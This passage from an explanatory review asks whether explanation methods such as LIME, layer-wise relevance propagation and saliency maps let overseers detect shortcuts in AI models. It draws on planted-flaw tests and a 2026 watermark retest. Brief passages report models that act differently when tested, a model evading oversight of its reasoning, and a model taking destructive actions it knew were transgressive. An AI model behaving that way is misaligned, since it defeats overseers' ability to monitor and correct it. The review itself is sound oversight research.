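# Can explanations show an overseer what an AI model uses? The evidence from tests with known answers

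## What explanations of AI models are meant to tell an overseer

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI model produced a particular output. Someone who writes a loan-approval rule by hand knows what the rule is. The developers of a neural network instead choose the training data and the training procedure, and training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs come out right. The developers don't write the resulting rule themselves, and they can't simply read it off the weights. An explanation method is a procedure for producing an explanation of an output, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a ranked list of the factors behind a credit score.

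Some people want explanations of AI models out of scientific curiosity, but a more practical reason is oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity by people who monitor an AI system and intervene when its operation or output creates a risk. Explanations are meant to help with the monitoring. If a doctor or loan officer can see what a model bases its outputs on, they should be able to notice when it gives right answers for bad reasons, before it does harm.

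That argument has four steps:

1. A model can score well on its tests while it relies on something that has nothing to do with the task.
2. An explanation reports what the model in fact relies on.
3. A person reads the explanation correctly.
4. That person then corrects the model, overrides it or refuses to use it.

Each step can fail while the others hold. If ordinary testing would have exposed the bad model anyway, the explanation adds little. A method's heat map can highlight the lungs when the model relied on a mark in the corner of the film. The map can correctly highlight the corner, but a radiologist can mistake that for noise. Or the radiologist can understand the map and have no say in what happens next. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a case of oversight without power. In 2020 the British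 exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An explanation can supply only the understanding to see that action is needed. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs both that understanding and the control to act.

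### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data that they held back from training. This test is weak at detecting whether a model relies on a shortcut, which is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful link to the task. The held-back data tends to come from the same source as the training data, so it is likely to contain the same shortcut, and a model that uses the shortcut scores well on both.

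In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

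The joint model probably achieved its score of 0.931 on the pooled test set partly by using which hospital each film came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH films, so the hospital alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. A model that ignored the images and ranked films by their hospital's average pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the same set. A network could also identify the hospital from the image for more than 99.9% of the films from both hospitals. The joint model's score fell to 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, where knowing the hospital can't help to tell one patient from another.

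Zech and colleagues then tested the suspicion. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the two hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence for the suspicion, though Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess how else the hospitals might differ.

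Testing on a third hospital's films exposed the problem without any explanation method. But *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, on COVID-19 X-rays, notes that researchers often assess such algorithms only on test data from the same population sample as the training data. A developer may also have no second source of data, or may not know which feature should vary between sources.

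The problem also arises outside medicine. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on brittle rules of thumb. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes a further difficulty with large language models: a model that passes a safety test may have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them.

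### A score with two terms

A toy model makes the argument easier to follow. Suppose a program reads chest films and computes

score = 3 × (hospital tag present) + 0.5 × (lesion present),

where each bracket is 1 if the thing is there and 0 if it isn't. The tag is a marker that one ward puts in the corner of its films. The program reports disease when the score is above 1.5.

A film with both a tag and a lesion gets a score of 3.5. A correct attribution, measured against a film with neither, gives 3 to the tag and 0.5 to the lesion, so the tag accounts for six sevenths of the score. A radiologist who saw those two numbers would know at once that something was wrong.

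Suppose the hospital tests the program on 200 of its own films, 100 from sick patients with a lesion and 100 from healthy patients without one. The ward with the tags treats mostly sick people, so 95 of the sick patients' films carry a tag and only 5 of the healthy patients' films do. The lesion term is too small to change the program's answer on any film, so the answer depends only on the tag. The program gets 190 of the 200 films right, or 95%. A program that detects lesions and errs on one film in twenty would have the same accuracy, and no amount of further testing on films like these would distinguish the two. In a second hospital, where half the sick patients' films and half the healthy patients' films carry tags, the tag-based program's accuracy drops to 50%.

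Another film, from a sick patient, has a lesion and no tag. Its score is 0.5, and the program misses the disease. If the method compares this film with one that has neither feature, a correct attribution gives 0.5 to the lesion and nothing to the tag, so it doesn't reveal the shortcut that caused the mistake. If the comparison is instead with the average film in this hospital, where tags and lesions each appear half the time, the missing tag gets −1.5 and the lesion gets +0.25. Both answers are arithmetically correct, but they differ because they use different baselines, the reference inputs against which the method compares the film. An overseer who doesn't know the baseline can easily misread the numbers.

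### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. Many saliency maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel were slightly different. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods, also work on tables and text. According to Barez and colleagues, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

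Concept scores use ideas a person would recognise, such as "lesion" or "striped", instead of pixels. A researcher collects examples of the concept and looks for a matching pattern in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output. Finding the pattern shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Testing whether it does generally requires an intervention, such as removing the pattern and checking whether the output changes.

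Identifying influential training examples traces an output back to the data that shaped it, which can reveal things a saliency map can't. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model learned to identify sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to the training images. They then ran Grad-CAM, a standard saliency method, on a misclassified test image. The map couldn't highlight the patch, because it was in the training images but not in the test image.

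A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to the input that flips the decision. Deleting the tag from the toy film lowers the score from 3.5 to 0.5 and changes the verdict, while deleting the lesion lowers it only to 3 and leaves the verdict the same. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the model may have learned a shortcut if the altered feature isn't a cause of the label. The study also describes good counterfactuals as hard to generate. Each should change a single concept, and together they should cover all the features the model uses.

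Language models can also explain themselves in words. Many now write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can ask any of them for reasons afterwards. These explanations are the easiest kind to read, but nothing in how a model produces text guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its answer.

Finally, researchers can read a model's activations directly. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, break activations into thousands of simpler components that people try to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer technique that translates activations into ordinary sentences.

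Which of these explanations an overseer can use depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also see the weights and activations. Some attribution methods and counterfactual searches need only queries. Methods that use gradients or read activations need white-box access. Finding influential examples requires the training data, which white-box access doesn't include. Casper and colleagues think explanations from black-box methods alone are often unreliable.

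Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model after training, and the model was not designed to be readable. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as the two-term score above, whose formula is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim of inherent interpretability still has to be checked. Researchers once treated attention, the weights with which a language model combines the words in its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

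### Why looking at an explanation doesn't settle whether it is true

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a person. Suppose a faulty method swapped the numbers in the toy example, giving 3 to the lesion and 0.5 to the tag. A radiologist would find this more plausible than the correct attribution, because radiologists look for lesions. But it would be false, and it would hide the fact the radiologist needed, which is that the model relies more on the tag than on the lesion.

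A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more damage than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Experts can't grade how faithful an explanation is to the model, because they don't know what the model did. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". When experts grade an explanation, they judge how well it fits their own idea of the task.

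Measuring whether explanations help people decide also can't show whether they reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works. Such a system might be useful, but nobody could use it to find a shortcut the model relies on.

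Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. In one method, erasure, they delete the words or pixels that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that such measures rest on different assumptions and that judgments of faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. Anthropic says it can't directly check whether its sentences about activations are accurate, so it trains a second copy of the model to rebuild the activation from the sentence alone and scores the match. A good match is encouraging but doesn't rule out that a sentence is partly invented, and Anthropic reports that some are.

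Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think no method will be strictly faithful. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

### Planting the answer

In a planted-flaw test, researchers build a shortcut, bias or rule into a model so that they know in advance what an explanation should reveal. They then check whether an explanation method reveals it. They can also show the explanation to people and see whether they notice the flaw. The first check gives evidence about whether explanations report what the model uses, and the second about whether people read them correctly.

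*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to identify the features that influence the prediction, even when the model has learned to rely on the wrong ones.

Researchers who plant a cue also have to confirm that the model uses it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a cue, such as a coloured patch or a tint, that matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. With ten types of clothing, the cue would match in 10% of images by chance. The study used two test sets of 5,000 images each, one that kept the link between cue and clothing type and one that broke it. A model that does well on the first set and badly on the second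 is using the cue, and an explanation of its outputs should show that.

Some tests lack this confirmation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and takes the shapes' outlines as the correct heat maps. It assumes that a model will go by the shapes, which is reasonable in such a simple setting.

In a stricter version of this test, *Hide and Seek* (2026) put a coloured block, one colour per class, into 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier each time. As a classifier comes to depend on the block, its accuracy on clean images falls, and a good method's scores for the real concepts in the picture should fall too. On a dataset of celebrity faces, one post hoc concept method's scores instead rose as accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.84). They were highest at 100%, where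 accuracy on clean images had collapsed. Without the planted block, an overseer could not have told that these scores were wrong.

Researchers can sometimes partly check an explanation without planting anything. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* started from saliency maps that suggested shortcuts, then edited the X-rays to test them. Swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray shifted the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. This confirms that the markers affected the predictions, but it can't show what else the models used. Researchers also have to suspect a feature before they can test it this way.

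A planted flaw such as a coloured block is much easier to find than most real shortcuts, so an overseer learns more when a method fails to find it than when it succeeds. If a method misses a cue that drives nearly every prediction, there is little reason to trust it on subtler ones, but finding that cue is only weak evidence that it would find them.

### Who expects explanations to do this job

Researchers are hopeful but fairly guarded about what explanations can tell an overseer. Barez and colleagues (November 2026) consider attribution methods useful for debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient alone when an overseer needs to know how the model computes its output. They see a stronger role for methods that intervene on a model's internals, especially for finding intentions that don't show in its outputs, though they call the belief that such understanding makes systems safer "largely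 untested". Lee and colleagues would treat explanation as a form of evaluation alongside accuracy, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they say many current claims are not. Gaube and colleagues write only that explainability "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight.

Regulators also want explanations, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) says that automated decision systems should offer a clear rationale for each decision, so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. Yet it also lists the idea that explainable AI improves human oversight among the flawed assumptions it identifies. The two positions are compatible, because a rationale can be necessary without being enough. A checklist from EDPS (2026), which EU institutions can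 use to assess their own oversight arrangements, builds on that report.

The AI laboratories rely most on explanations. OpenAI's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to monitor chains of thought "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy", because it lets the company oversee a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Anthropic used its translated activations in safety audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 cites readings of the model's internals as evidence that the model is aware, while taking certain destructive actions, that they are transgressive.

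People disagree about how long the laboratories can count on readable reasoning. TNW (2026) reported in September that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI describes this as an open research priority. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting" for the risk of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

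## The wolf and watermark demonstrations, and what a 2026 retest found

Two demonstrations made the early case for explanations. In the first, an explanation showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In the second, a heat map showed that a classifier was recognising horses by a photographer's tag in the corner. Both classifiers did rely on these shortcuts. In February 2026 another team tested five heat-map methods on a model that had not learned to use a watermark as a shortcut. All five methods still highlighted the watermark.

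### Wolves, huskies and LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output at a time and needs only black-box access. For an image it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
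3. Run the model on every copy and record the output, such as the probability of "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, with one coefficient per patch and a cap on how many patches can have one.

The coefficients are the explanation. A patch with a large positive coefficient is one whose removal tends to lower the output. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises the sum, over all copies z, of

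π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the real model's output and π(z) is the weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²) for a copy at distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly it falls. For text, LIME removes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues note that patches can't express every feature. For example, no single patch is responsible when a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also note that a weighted sum may fit badly where the model is strongly non-linear.

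They also tested LIME against known answers. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten words in any review, so the researchers knew which words each classifier used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that its explanations were faithful, though for models far simpler than an image network.

For the wolf demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight outputs were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students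 answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures, and answered the questions again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the conditions were favourable. The ten pictures included both telling mistakes, and 12 students had thought of the background before they saw any explanation. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. No one saw explanations of a classifier that ignored snow, so the test doesn't show whether the students would have blamed snow there too.

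Another experiment in the paper did include a comparison. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" scored 94.0% on held-back posts, partly by using words with no connection to either subject. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6%. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, whereas choosing by test score alone would have meant picking the wrong one.

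### A horse classifier and a photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs white-box access. It starts from the model's output score and divides it up, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share:

1. Run the image through the network and record how much each neuron contributes to each neuron in the next layer.
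2. Give the output neuron a "relevance" equal to the output score.
3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Repeat down to the pixels and draw their shares as a heat map.

If neuron i contributes z_ij to neuron j, and R_j is the relevance of j, then i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j.

The shares in each layer add up to the original score.

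LRP has several variants, which can produce different heat maps for the same prediction. Suppose a neuron has relevance 6 and its three inputs contribute 4, 4 and −2. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 4, 4 and −2. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, weighting the positive ones by a chosen number α and the negative ones by another, β. With α = 2 and β = −1, the inputs get 6, 6 and −6. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 3, 3 and 0. Each set adds up to 6.

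Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network first trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small regions of an image statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%. On some horse pictures, however, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map was concentrated on the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which researchers had not noticed in years of using the collection.

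The team then checked this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added a tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier switched its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are direct evidence that it relied on the tag. The heat map suggested what to edit, but the results would be just as convincing if someone had thought of the edits by luck.

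Checking heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, which shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. It separated the horse pictures in which the classifier's map centred on the tag from those in which it centred on the horse or on wooden hurdles. It also helped them find a shortcut in the neural network that they had missed when checking the maps themselves. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a clue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

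### The retest with cats and dogs

The horse demonstration showed a highlighted tag in a model that relied on the tag, but a fair test also needs models that don't. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) included such models in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 neural networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

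They confirmed reliance by testing every network on all three versions. AUROC in the table is the same measure as AUC in the pneumonia study described earlier.

| Watermark in training | AUROC, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats marked | AUROC, half of each marked | AUROC, none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

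The networks in the first row did best when the watermark was a clue to the animal and dropped to 0.79 when it wasn't, which shows they had learned the shortcut. The networks in the second row were trained on just as many watermarks, but the watermarks barely affected their performance.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heat maps for all the networks. They used Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of LRP. To score a map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average importance of all the pixels. A score of 1 means that the area got no special emphasis.

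With the LRP-ε variant, marked cat pictures scored 1.97 on average for networks that had learned the shortcut, 1.76 for networks trained on the balanced version, and 2.32 for networks that had never seen a watermark. The same pictures without the mark scored between 1.08 and 1.19. The watermark therefore stood out for all three groups, and most for the networks that had never seen one and so could not have learned it as a shortcut.

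The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in scores (R²), depending on the method. Whether a network had learned from the first version or the balanced one explained only 2% or 3%. This small difference was in the right direction and statistically clear across 1,440 test pictures, but nobody could reliably see it in a single map. When Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark, training explained between 8% and 31%. That increase isn't evidence in the methods' favour, because those networks' maps gave the watermark extra importance.

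For comparison, the team applied an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. It scored 1.79 on the marked cat pictures, about the same as the attribution methods.

A second experiment changed the brightness of the whole picture instead of adding a watermark. The scores of networks that had learned to use brightness to tell animals from vehicles fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness stopped being a clue. Yet the importance that four of the five methods assigned to the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and hardly at all on what the network had learned.

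The oddest result came from changing how the computer stores a picture. Normally 0 means black and 1 means the brightest value, but Clark and colleagues reversed this and trained new networks. These performed about as well as the old ones, since the pictures contained the same information. Yet Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the pale mark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. It is hard to see how a faithful account of what a network uses could reverse because of a convention for storing colours.

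### How much a highlighted watermark should change an overseer's mind

An example with made-up numbers shows why the comparison matters. Suppose that, unknown to the overseer, 20 of 100 models rely on a watermark. The heat map highlights the watermark in 95% of the models that rely on it and in 95% of those that don't. The overseer therefore sees a highlighted watermark in 19 of the 20 models that rely on it and 76 of the 80 that don't. Of these 95 models, 20% rely on the watermark, the same proportion as in the original 100.

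If the map instead highlights the watermark in only 10% of the good models, the overseer sees it highlighted in 19 bad models and 8 good ones, so a highlighted watermark means a 70% chance that the model is bad. The method catches no more bad models than before, but the ratio of the highlighting rate in bad models to the rate in good models rises from 1 to 9.5, and the odds that a highlighted model is bad rise by the same factor.

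A demonstration on a model with a known flaw gives information only about the first rate, which is how often explanations highlight a feature the model uses. The wolf and horse demonstrations were both of this kind, except that Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared two classifiers. Clark and colleagues didn't count maps as "highlighted" or "not highlighted", so their results don't give the ratio of the two rates directly, but the scores were similar enough to suggest a ratio close to 1 for these methods and pictures. If the rates were 95% and 90%, a highlighted watermark would raise the chance that the model uses it from 20% to about 21%.

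The edits still show that the horse classifier relied on the tag, but these results undermine the idea that the tag was highlighted for that reason. It may have been highlighted simply because it was conspicuous.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers had reason to suspect this before 2026. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in which they destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its heat maps changed. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network. It memorised the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images.

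Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had become random, and the sizes of the pixel scores stayed similar. But the scores' signs changed, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost at once.

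Adebayo and colleagues explain that the outlines survive because Integrated Gradients and LRP-ε come close to multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient. Even if the gradients are random, the product still looks like a noisy copy of the picture. A pixel stored as 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the network does with it, so a white digit on a black background produces a heat map in the shape of the digit. This would also explain much of the colour-storage result, since reversing the colour code changes which pixels are close to 0.

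The random-weight test has its own problems. Its result depends on the metric used to compare the maps, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the metrics in the 2018 paper distinguished maps that looked almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that even an untrained network's architecture processes images in a structured way. A map that survives randomisation may therefore contain real information about the architecture, though none about what the network learned.

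Passing the test doesn't prove much either. An overseer rarely needs explanations to tell a working model from a random one, because measuring accuracy is enough. It is harder to tell apart two models that both work when only one uses a shortcut, and Clark and colleagues' comparison is closer to that problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to other kinds of explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to match the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had checked many spots without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some matched by chance. The paper calls an AI result a "dead salmon" when researchers run a full analysis on a system known to contain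 no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The paper took the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns that matched whether a review was positive. Many combinations of layer and pattern passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could also predict the sentiment to some extent. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the significant patterns. Probe results are harder to deal with, because a probe's accuracy can be well above chance and still no higher than it would be on a random network.

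The components that sparse autoencoders find have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable components in randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Text is itself structured, and some of that structure probably survives a pass through random weights. A component can therefore be easy to label even when the model has learned nothing, though this doesn't mean that components found in a trained model are illusory.

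*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model, and describes partly trained versions as another useful comparison. For probes, comparing against a randomised copy removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. But the paper calls this test a low bar. The deeper problem, it argues, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. For instance, researchers have altered images so that a model's output stayed the same while the attribution map changed completely.

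### What defenders of attribution can answer

The best objection to the 2026 retest is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every pixel's score before averaging, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it counted alike. The watermark should count towards "dog" in a network that uses it as a clue, but towards neither animal in a network trained on the balanced version. Absolute values hide that difference. For Integrated Gradients in 2018, signs were what separated trained networks from random ones. Signed maps might therefore have done better in the retest, though the 2018 result doesn't establish this, because telling a trained network from a random one is much easier than telling two trained networks apart.

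A second objection is that the team used default settings. They did this on purpose, partly to match earlier work and partly because tuning a method requires pictures in which the important region is already marked. An overseer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such pictures, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to fix the methods by tuning them.

The retest also doesn't reproduce the horse demonstration exactly. Its αβ settings match the ones Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their neural network, whose map highlighted the horse and rider. The map that highlighted the tag was made for the Fisher vector classifier with a different combination of LRP rules, and Clark and colleagues tested no classifiers of that kind. In LRP's favour, when Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the neural network's map didn't change, which is correct for a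 network that ignores the tag. However, they illustrated this with only one picture.

Defenders can also question what the retest counts as a mistake, because a model can use a watermark without treating it as a clue to the answer. A network trained on the balanced version may need to detect the mark to discount it and recognise the animal underneath. Even for networks that had never seen a watermark, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had one. Some of the importance those maps give the watermark may therefore be faithful. This defence can't explain why the maps reversed with the colour code. Even if it is right, an overseer may reject a sound model if the map looks the same whether the model exploits the watermark or discounts it.

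The retest covered five methods and one fairly small type of network. It didn't include plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME. LIME may do better, since it changes the picture and records how the output responds. Greying out a patch that the model doesn't use should barely change the output, although an unfamiliar grey patch can itself affect the output. The wolf demonstration has therefore not been refuted, but it still lacks the control that Clark and colleagues added to the horse demonstration.

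Finally, defenders can say that a heat map only has to suggest what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used theirs this way and found the padding shortcut, which nobody had suspected. Some evidence also suggests that explanations help with repairs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared ways of correcting models when data is scarce and the shortcut is strong, and found that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent of them trains the model on counterfactual images. Most of the rest need labels that show which images contain the shortcut, so someone must already have found it. SpRAy struggled with complex features and with shortcuts that had very few exceptions in the data when the study used it to produce those labels.

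When an overseer uses a heat map to choose which parts of a picture to edit, a map that highlights too much is tolerable, because the edits let the overseer find and discard the false alarms. Leaving out the shortcut is more dangerous. With the reversed colour code, three of the five methods gave the watermark area less importance when the mark was present, even in networks that relied on it, so an overseer using those maps might never have tried editing the watermark.

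## Can people find a shortcut they have not been told about?

Editing a picture can confirm that a model relies on a watermark, but an overseer first has to think of the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find shortcuts they don't already know about. They describe an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag on the film, but nobody has told her this, and she must find it using only the explanations.

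The researchers concluded that the methods they tested don't reveal an unknown shortcut. Their results support the weaker claim that explanations made people who hadn't been told about a shortcut a little warier of a model that had one, but not wary enough to reject it.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

The team planted three shortcuts: a text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. The paper calls the blur "non-visible", presumably because it doesn't stand out as an object in the picture. They used three collections of images:

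- hand X-rays, which the models sorted into five stages of bone development (12,282 training images)
- knee X-rays, which the models sorted into five grades of arthritis (5,778 training images)
- photographs of ten breeds of dog

Each shortcut appeared in only one class. For example, the team put the tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut, using a measure they call the spurious score. It starts from images that don't contain the shortcut and that the model assigns to some class other than the shortcut's. The researchers add the shortcut to each image and count how many the model now assigns to the shortcut's class. In symbols, for a shortcut that goes with class j, the score is

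P(model predicts j once the shortcut is added | model did not predict j before).

Suppose the model labels 40 of 200 untagged test films "pre-puberty". The researchers exclude those 40 and paste a tag on the other 160, and the model changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them. The score is 144/160, or 0.9. If the model had changed its answer for only 8 films, the score would have been 0.05.

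Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 on one of the three shortcuts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on all three for every class. These are extreme cases. The pneumonia network described earlier probably used the hospital as one clue among several, and a network like that could fall between the two thresholds. Shortcuts that a model uses only some of the time are probably harder to find than the ones in this test.

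### SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions

The team tested four feature attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad. Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, because a pixel's gradient can change a lot between two nearly identical pictures. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the gradients:

M(x) = (1/N) × Σ ∇f(x + noise).

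The team added noise to 50 copies of each picture, with a standard deviation of 15% of the range of values in the picture. If a pixel's gradient was 5, −3, 4 and 2 in four copies, SmoothGrad would give it the average, 2.

Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on an idea that a person has chosen. It works like this:

1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as films with a tag, and other images that don't.
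2. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets using the model's activations in one layer. The classifier's weights form a vector v, which points in the direction of "more tag".
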